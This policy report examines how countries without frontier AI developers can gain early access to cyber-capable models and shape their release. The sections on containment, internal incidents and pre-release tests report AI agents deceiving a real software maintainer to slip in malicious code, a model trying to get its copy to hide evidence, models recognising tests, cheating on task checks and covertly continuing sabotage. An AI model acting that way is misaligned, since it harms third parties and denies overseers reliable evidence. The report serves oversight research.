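# How countries without frontier AI developers can gain early access to new models and influence their release

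## Why early access to cyber-capable models matters to countries that do not build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a few companies train such models, nearly all of them in the United States and China, and these developers decide who may use their models and when. Those decisions began to matter much more to other countries in 2026, because some frontier models had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to affect national security. These cyber-capable models can help a tax office find and fix flaws in its own systems, or help an intruder find the same flaws and break in. Whoever gets a model first has a head start, and a country without its own developer has no automatic right to early access.

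### Which countries count

In this report, a non-frontier country is one where no domestically controlled company builds frontier models. The term also covers the European Union. The closest published definition is that of an "AI middle-power" in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Its test is whether any developer headquartered in the jurisdiction had, by 30 July 2026, trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers. A country with no such developer may still have a big market or laws that its neighbours copy, but it has to govern models from companies that it can neither license nor tax. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

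France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of computing power put both companies below the threshold for frontier developers, so Schwab and colleagues class their home countries as middle powers. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, since it measures only what went into a model. The classification still seems right here. France benefits somewhat from having a supplier under its own law, but that supplier does not give it a say over the American models that worry its security agencies.

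Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, but its American parent company, Alphabet, has the final say on Gemini releases. Britain has legal authority over people and offices in London, but that does not give it authority over a release. It is therefore a non-frontier country when judged by control, although judging by location alone would group it with the United States and China. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also includes Britain among the middle powers.

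### How a model reaches the public, and where a government can come in

Release usually goes in four stages, though they can overlap and a developer can skip one.

A developer's own staff first use and test a new model internally, and outsiders normally see nothing at this stage. Only the home government, which has legal authority over the developer, can insist on seeing the model. The risks can start this early. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, and two developers each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues note that AISI alone recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

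Next, the developer may let a few outside testers try the model. It may then offer the model only to selected organisations, which is called a restricted release, and some models never go beyond this stage. The last stage is general release, when anyone can subscribe or, with an open-weight model, download the trained parameters and run them. By then a foreign government can buy and regulate the model like any other product, but criminals and hostile states can also get it.

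Pre-release access is any use of a model by an outside body before general release. There are two easily confused kinds. Evaluation access lets a tester measure a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. AISI had this kind of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its job, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, was to find out whether the model was a step change and where the risk lay. Defensive access lets an organisation find and fix flaws in its own systems. Mozilla used the same model this way to repair Firefox. A country can easily have one kind of access without the other. British testers knew in April how well Mythos Preview attacked a simulated company network, but that did not give a British hospital's security team access to the model.

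Early access does not in itself give a country power over the release decision. A tester can report that a model is dangerous, and a defender can ask for another month to patch, but the developer can ignore both. Anthropic itself chose to hold Mythos Preview back. Even the United States, in an executive order in early June 2026, asked developers to submit their models voluntarily for 30 days of testing.

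### What changed in April 2026

Until 7 April, a government that wanted the best available model could usually wait for its release and pay for it. That day, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it. The company claimed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws, or "zero-days", in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic supplied the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing, whose named members were mainly American technology companies and banks. US agencies and AISI also had access.

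Others had to ask for access. Chatham House reported that by early June Anthropic had offered the EU access after talks, and had reportedly agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. OpenAI had meanwhile made a restricted release of GPT-5.5-Cyber and decided to give the European Commission access. Most of the world's governments and central banks still had no access. They used the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else, but had to rely on a private company's account of how exposed they were.

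### What the figures for Mythos Preview measure

The AI Security Institute (AISI) could check some of the developer's claims and compare the model with earlier ones, because it has run cyber tests on models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a prepared target to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

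Such exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in sequence. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with an average of 22 steps. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 came second, with an average of 16.

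Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had also given it network access and told it to attack. AISI judged that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once it had a way in, but could not tell from the tests whether it would succeed against good defences. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is poor evidence of whether it could attack industrial targets. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, so a patient attacker with more money would probably have done better.

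These results were out of date within weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in mid-May that a newer version had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The pace may matter more than any one score to a government that takes six months to negotiate access to a model.

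Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number extraordinary and quoted Mozilla's comparison with the 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 that came from using Opus 4.6.

However, Mozilla counted bugs, not successful attacks. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of the bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug and that the bug causes a kind of memory error attackers can often use. Mozilla does not generally build an exploit to check whether they can. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker would usually need to chain several of these bugs together. Mozilla's logs show that an earlier redesign of the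 browser blocked many attempts by the models.

Mozilla credits the increase from 22 bugs to 271 to both a better model and a better system for using it. Between the two efforts, it built its own system for running models over the code in parallel and having them produce test cases that prove each bug is real. Mozilla had already found serious bugs with models that anyone could buy, and it advises other projects to begin with those, which is encouraging for countries without early access. Its experience also suggests that early access is most useful to organisations that have already prepared for it. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and a ministry that received Mythos Preview without staff to sort and fix the bugs it found would have gained mostly a long list of problems.

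Early access is more urgent if rival developers can quickly match a new model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that sceptics who thought the alarm overdone pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's May tests put the newer Mythos ahead of GPT-5.5. If the sceptics were nonetheless right, Anthropic looks less exceptional, but the case for early access is stronger, because a rival had caught up within weeks and defenders had only those weeks to use their lead. Anthropic itself released a successor, Claude Mythos 5, in June.

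### Why weeks count: the PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, an open-source programming language, runs an estimated 70% of websites. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, noticed signs in 2024 of a problem in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it, the possible fixes risked breaking existing programs, and the developers could not agree on a fix, so the problem went unfixed for two years.

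On 30 July 2026 Calif, a small American security firm, began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools at the Foundation's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that the old flaw let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. OpenAI's researchers identified the same cause that day. Calif is one of a select group of companies, agencies and research organisations with early access to unreleased models. DT Next's *AI Discovered a Critical Security Flaw Underpinning Websites* reports that Calif made the initial finding with GPT-5.6 Sol and built the exploit with an unreleased OpenAI model.

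The repair took ten weeks and required major changes to PHP's core. During that time, the security firm Wiz reported a new way of attacking on 24 August, and OpenAI reported another on 18 September. The maintainers set the release for 22 October and gave software distributors the patch in advance, under embargo.

The plan failed in its last two days, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which draws on the Foundation's own account. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread on forums and social media. At 19:30 the PHP project brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour later Calif published a video of the attack by mistake, and copies spread after it took the video down. At 07:41 the next morning Chainguard, one of the firms with the advance patch, released repaired software more than six hours early, so attackers could analyse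 it while most users still had no fix. The official patch followed on 21 October.

Someone may have known about the flaws even earlier. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) reported that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the patch, and could not explain how the attacker had learnt of them. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* cited a security company founder who said that attempts rose from thousands to tens of thousands within minutes of the patch's release, and soon into the millions. A public patch shows attackers what was wrong, and they act on it quickly. When WordPress repaired a serious flaw in July 2026, the first attacks came about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026).

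Governments far from Silicon Valley improvised that day. Japan's prime minister asked everyone to act that same night. Finnish government websites went partly offline. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that Dutch government services and London's Metropolitan Police took sites offline, and that the Australian Signals Directorate took down cyber.gov.au, which hosted its guidance on the problem.

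The damage has been smaller than these measures might suggest. About three weeks after the patch, there were only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the threat was exaggerated, partly because the attack is hard to carry out on a live system. The worst recorded intrusion went through firewalls that run PHP and reached a US government-affiliated network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. But on 19 November, more than half of the roughly 50 million vulnerable servers still lacked the fix, according to a count by the security firm Censys reported in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

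In August, an outside government needed the warning most of all. With ten weeks' notice, it could have listed its PHP servers, including the ones hidden inside network equipment, and had workarounds ready. Access to the model itself would have helped less, because someone had already found the flaw and the slow part was the repair, which depended on PHP's maintainers. But access to models can also bring early warning, as it did for Calif, which knew of the flaw first because it was using them. OpenAI says that it and its partners brought in the White House, two other US government bodies and "international partners", whom MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* does not identify.

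OpenAI expects many more such findings and has proposed a standing procedure for them. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes a version in which governments are told third, after the people who confirm and repair the flaw and the affected organisations that need time to prepare. The software's maintainers would make the final decision about who hears early, based on an organisation's protective role, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. Nationality is not a criterion, so a Finnish or Kenyan cyber agency could qualify in principle. Secrecy may be the hardest criterion to meet. Calif and Chainguard both had their advance knowledge legitimately and let it out too soon, which gives maintainers and developers a good reason to tell few organisations.

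## What a government tester receives and what it must be able to do

Developers' fear of leaks also affects the access they give government testers. A government body that wants to test an unreleased model is asking a company to expose a valuable secret, often with the model's safety features switched off. Developers regularly agree to this for the British and American governments, but they control most of the process, and a tester has to bring its own staff, equipment and security.

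### The steps of a test

Government testing depends on an agreement that the developer can refuse to sign. Neither the United States nor Britain requires developers to take part. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated theirs, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American developer was now taking part voluntarily. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but would not rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

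Other governments cannot copy the newest American terms. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Next, the developer decides whether it trusts the tester's security. No international standard exists, so each developer sets its own and can turn a tester away. A 2026 paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, recommends that testers pass a security assessment before they get any access, that their staff be screened and that their login credentials expire automatically (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

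The developer then gives the tester access to a version of the model, usually through a connection to its own servers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. It received the final version and a "railfree" one without safeguards (METR, 2026). It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risks. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can end the tester's access at any time. The developer also chooses which version to provide, and some testers get an early snapshot that differs from the model later released to the public.

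The tester runs the tests, can stop them at any time, and can refuse to reach a verdict. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models, gave no formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports this case in a list of testing times, compiled from developers' and testers' reports with an AI model's help and some spot checks.

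Testers report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. From May 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse on a weekly cycle to speed up improvements, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). OpenAI also changed how it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss at the suggestion of outside reviewers, who, like AISI, could not veto a release. The company rejected some of their suggestions and published its reasons.

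The developer may control publication too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that require private testers to get written approval before they publish. The contracts treat an unreleased model's outputs, and anything a tester discovers by using it, as confidential. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, but acknowledges that the company had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. A government that wants to warn its own hospitals before a model comes out should negotiate the right to do so at the start.

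### Levels of access and their risks

Hurel and colleagues sort testers' access into three levels. With "black-box" access, a tester can only send the model requests, see its answers and read basic documentation. This is enough to find some weaknesses, but the tester may misjudge why the model behaved as it did. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's workings, such as the raw chain of thought and the probabilities it gives to possible next words. It may also let the tester fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). "White-box" access covers everything, including the weights (the model's trained parameters), the training data and internal documents about the model's design and the developer's own test findings.

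A version with reduced safeguards does not fit neatly on this scale. The tester may only be sending ordinary requests, but the model answers many it would normally refuse. For cyber testing, this is probably more useful than seeing the weights, since it shows what an attacker could do after getting round the filters. CAISI says developers frequently supply such versions, but anyone who steals the tester's credentials gets an unprotected model.

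A tester can learn things from internal documents and briefings that it would be unlikely to find by questioning the model. For example, OpenAI told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each of eight risks. A "high" rating means the attack or leak would be significantly harder without that access. The table lists the high ratings, with black-box access as level 1 and white-box access as level 3.

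| Kind of access | Level | What the tester sees or can do | Risks rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1–2 | Answers and refusals; at level 2, raw reasoning and word probabilities | Bypassing safeguards |
| Settings | 1–2 | Hidden instructions that shape the model's behaviour | None |
| Tools and connections | 1–2 | Running code, reaching outside systems | Access that outlasts the test |
| Test data and results | 1–2 | Known weaknesses, defences and threat models | Accidental exposure |
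| Training data | 2–3 | How the developer built the model | Rebuilding its capabilities; accidental exposure |
| Reading the internals | 2–3 | Architecture, internal activity and, at level 3, all the weights | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Changing the internals | 2–3 | Fine-tuning, removing safety controls | Tampering; bypassing safeguards; use in real attacks; access that outlasts the test |
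| Computing infrastructure | 2–3 | Servers and networks that run the model | Stolen credentials; access that outlasts the test |

Permission to change a model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access overall. Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from ordinary queries as medium, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them. Test results also need protection, since a report on which attacks got past the safeguards would help an attacker.

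These ratings are only indicative. They draw on published research, known incidents and consultations with 39 experts, but few leaks from testers have become public. Google funded the study, which covers private testers but not government regulators. Governments probably attract more foreign spies, though many also have long experience of keeping secrets.

A country mainly worried about cyberattacks should probably ask for a version of the model with reduced safeguards and its raw chain of thought, rather than the weights. It would have to protect the weights, and a small institute might not be able to do much with them. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its experiments on how dangerous gpt-oss could become after malicious fine-tuning, rather than repeat them, because few organisations other than the big developers have the necessary infrastructure.

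### What the country must supply

A testing body needs security-cleared staff, some of whom know how hostile states and criminals work. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) explains that working out how a model could lead to real harm often takes highly sensitive information about attackers. State testers have an advantage here. For example, CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across the US government can take part. Other staff have to write the tasks and marking schemes, and measure how well people do on the same tasks, so that testers can interpret a model's scores.

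The body also needs computers that it can isolate from its other systems. A new institute does not have to build its own software for running tests, because AISI gives away the software it uses, Inspect. The institute would still need cyber ranges, the simulated networks that models attack, ideally ones that resemble the hospital or electricity networks it wants to protect.

Testing costs more with each additional model and repetition. In July 2026, AISI did 122 runs with seven models just to compare a new range with an old one. OpenAI offers private testers payment or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. A government might be able to get free use too, but it would look more independent if it paid.

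Testers may find time harder to get than money, because the developer decides how long they have. In 2024, AISI planned its tests in tiers and moved up a tier when the results were worrying. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Tests with more manual work, including some probing by experts, took another one to two weeks. The deepest assessments, which could include studies of how much a model helps people do harmful tasks, took several weeks.

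Developers often allow less time than that. According to miclchen, AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. AISI has probably become faster since 2024, but three days would barely have been enough for its automated tests. An institute that starts recruiting experts or building a range when the model arrives will not be ready before its testing time runs out.

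### Why testers need containment

The 19 unsanctioned actions mentioned earlier came from AISI's July exercise. They all took place on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to win approval for it, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that the institute had never seen a clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

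AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to fetch tools as a real attacker would, so they had not broken out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. On 28 July its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

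Private testers have had similar trouble. Irregular, a security firm, told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The fictional target of the exercise happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August.

AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block actions, and its staff will have to justify internet access for each test. A new institute should have all of this before its first test. AISI had been testing models for more than two years when this happened, and a beginner is unlikely to do better with weaker controls. Developers may well require these controls anyway. After the two incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope, internet access, isolation, monitoring and stopping rules with outside testers. RUSI's matrix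 is little help here, because Hurel and colleagues concentrated on human attackers and human error and largely set aside misbehaviour by the model itself.

### Whether a country could rely on private evaluators

A country that cannot afford all this might hope to use private evaluators' reports instead. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators that will study its models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including some unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

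Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to judge the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended. Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will help find and fix problems during training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

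OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). It can also restrict the evidence Apollo publishes, though it agreed not to hide anything merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

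Critics had expected more, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, argued in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that an independent investigation would not let the company decide so much of what investigators see. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, welcomed the work as a first step but pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

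A more basic problem for a country worried about cyber-capable models is that none of the four projects is designed to measure how well a model attacks networks. The projects' reports may also come too late, since Apollo's team alone will need four months and a cyber-capable model can lose its lead within weeks. Transluce will not be able to publish what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust formal oversight.

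So a country should not rely on these reports to decide when to warn its hospitals or patch its servers. They could still help it judge how far to trust a developer's own tests. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, may be the most useful to foreign governments, as it is due to cover how OpenAI uses test results in deciding on a release. A country could also hire an evaluator under a contract that lets its agencies see the findings before release. The country would still need the developer's permission, but it could choose the questions.

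### What a pre-release test can miss

Sceptics doubt that pre-release tests are worth the effort, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. It did so most often in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. OpenAI warned in September 2025 that the field was unprepared for models that recognise tests and whose reasoning people cannot read.

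A model can also change after the test. The developer may update it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview within weeks, or connect it to new tools, and outsiders may find better ways to use it.

Even a simple score is hard to interpret when a model cheats on the test. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or broke the rules. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR trusted neither figure. A government that received only one of these figures would not know how much it depended on the way METR counted cheating.

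If a model takes over a simulated network in a pre-release test, it has the skill to do so, whether or not it treated the network as real. If it fails, it may have been holding back, so the sceptics are right that a good result proves little. Pre-release tests are therefore much better at revealing dangerous capabilities than at showing that a model is safe. AISI has never declared a model safe, and it wrote in 2024 that the science was too young to certify one as such.

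Better test design can reveal some of the behaviour that goes unseen when a model recognises a test. AISI found that Mythos Preview did not sabotage research tasks unprompted. But when AISI started it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors, mostly covertly. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers cannot determine this through a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

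Verma and Tkeshelashvili would keep pre-release tests but rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and reauthorising them at intervals. AISI likewise suggests fresh tests when a model gains new tools or when outsiders find new ways round its safeguards. A country without a frontier developer would find it hard to monitor a model in use, because the developer holds most of the data about how people use it. The country should therefore use its bargaining power to secure more than a single test before release, by also asking to retest the model after major updates and to receive reports of serious incidents.

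## Company programmes that give selected defenders early use

In 2026, security teams that wanted to use new models for defence usually got access through programmes run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described these programmes as a new centre of power in cybersecurity, because the companies now help decide which defenders can use the most capable tools.

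### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations whose software runs on other people's machines. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, all American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard about it on 7 April.

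Members could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to scan code, test compiled programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on their own systems). It offered up to $100 million in free use. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

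Anthropic asked for little in return. Members were to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised to publish within 90 days what it had learnt, including whatever it could disclose about the flaws members had fixed. The published terms do not require members to tell a government what they find.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), an announcement meant to attract more customers, says that some members later reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July. It also says that one analyst at Booz Allen, an American government contractor, reviewed eight live systems in twelve days, which the company says would otherwise have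 taken a larger team several months. The vulnerability totals count flaws found, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching them is now the slow part.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its early-access programme. The White House had reportedly blocked an earlier plan to expand it to 120 in total, according to ORF Middle East, a think tank. The new members included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations and governments rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic also chose organisations whose code could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

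### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-5.5-Cyber

OpenAI relied less on invitations. Defenders apply to its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, and OpenAI checks who they are and what work they do, then loosens the model's filters for those it approves. On 7 May it added GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, as a limited preview for organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allows. If a user asks for code that exploits a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers something safer, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the exploit, so that a defender can check whether a patch works, but will not run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it, and in OpenAI's demonstration it broke into a test server.

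Users of the most permissive models need phishing-resistant logins, and those with GPT-5.5-Cyber also face stronger identity checks and closer monitoring. Trusted Access still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI wants feedback from its partners, but its announcements do not require them to share the flaws they find with each other or with any government.

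OpenAI did not intend the May preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Countries outside the scheme therefore mainly lacked permission to use capabilities that GPT-5.5 already had. With the full version on 22 June, they also lacked access to a more capable model. It turned known flaws into working exploits in 39.5% of cases on one benchmark, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5.

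The full version was part of a wider programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) combines Trusted Access with a tool that scans code and drafts patches, and with Patch the Planet, which pays security experts to help open-source projects. It also lets nearly 30 security and consulting firms use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the services they sell. The firms' customers benefit from the model but cannot use it directly. Several of the firms are based outside the US, including Capgemini in France and Check Point in Israel, so a hospital may be able to benefit by hiring one even if its government has no agreement with OpenAI.

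OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. The programme's home page, *Daybreak*, invites state and local governments, critical-infrastructure operators, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers to register. The list does not include national governments, and its wording suggests that OpenAI mainly had American applicants in mind.

### Who received access outside the United States

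Anthropic declined to name the organisations that joined in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so the evidence varies a lot between countries. Canada has some of the best evidence, since its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the federal government had joined, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* identified the body as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. In South Korea, a science ministry official told The Korea Times (2026) that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which responds to cyber incidents, had joined and secured access.

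The longest list of countries comes from the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, which relied on one unnamed person. Capital Brief's summary of that report also mentions Britain and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had separately reported, a day before the expansion, that ENISA would get access, also citing unnamed people. OpenAI was more open and published a list of the governments it had agreements with, but did not say which national agencies would use the models.

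In the table, "reported" means that the claim rests on unnamed people.

| Country or body | Who received access | What and when (2026) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Government: Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Mythos Preview, 2 June | Confirmed by minister |
| South Korea | Government: KISA | Mythos Preview, by 3 June | Confirmed by ministry official |
| South Korea | Companies: Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
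| Japan | Not named | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
| Australia, New Zealand | Not named | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
| India | Not named | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
| India | Company: Data Ingenious | Mythos 5.2, November | Announced by the company |
| Britain | Government: AISI, for evaluation | Mythos Preview, April | Confirmed by AISI |
| Britain | Not named | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
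| France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | Not named | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
| Belgium | Companies based there: Euroclear, Swift | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
| European Union | EU agency: ENISA | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
| NATO | Alliance | Mythos Preview, June | Reported |
| Five Eyes | Not as an alliance; its four non-US members appear separately | None | No report of joint access |
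| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea | Governments, agencies not named | OpenAI's Trusted Access, by 22 June | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| European Union | EU institutions, including ENISA | OpenAI's Trusted Access, by 22 June | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Britain, France, Israel | Companies: Darktrace, NCC Group and Sophos; Capgemini; Check Point | GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's partner programme, June | Confirmed by OpenAI |

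The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Financial Times used the name to describe some of the countries on its list. Readers could easily misread this as meaning that the alliance itself has access.

A country's place on the list is also weak evidence that its government has access. Belgium may be listed only because Euroclear, which settles securities trades, and Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, are based there. The evidence that the Japanese and Australian governments have had access to OpenAI's models is much stronger than the evidence that anyone in either country had Mythos. For New Zealand and NATO, the only evidence is the Financial Times' unnamed source.

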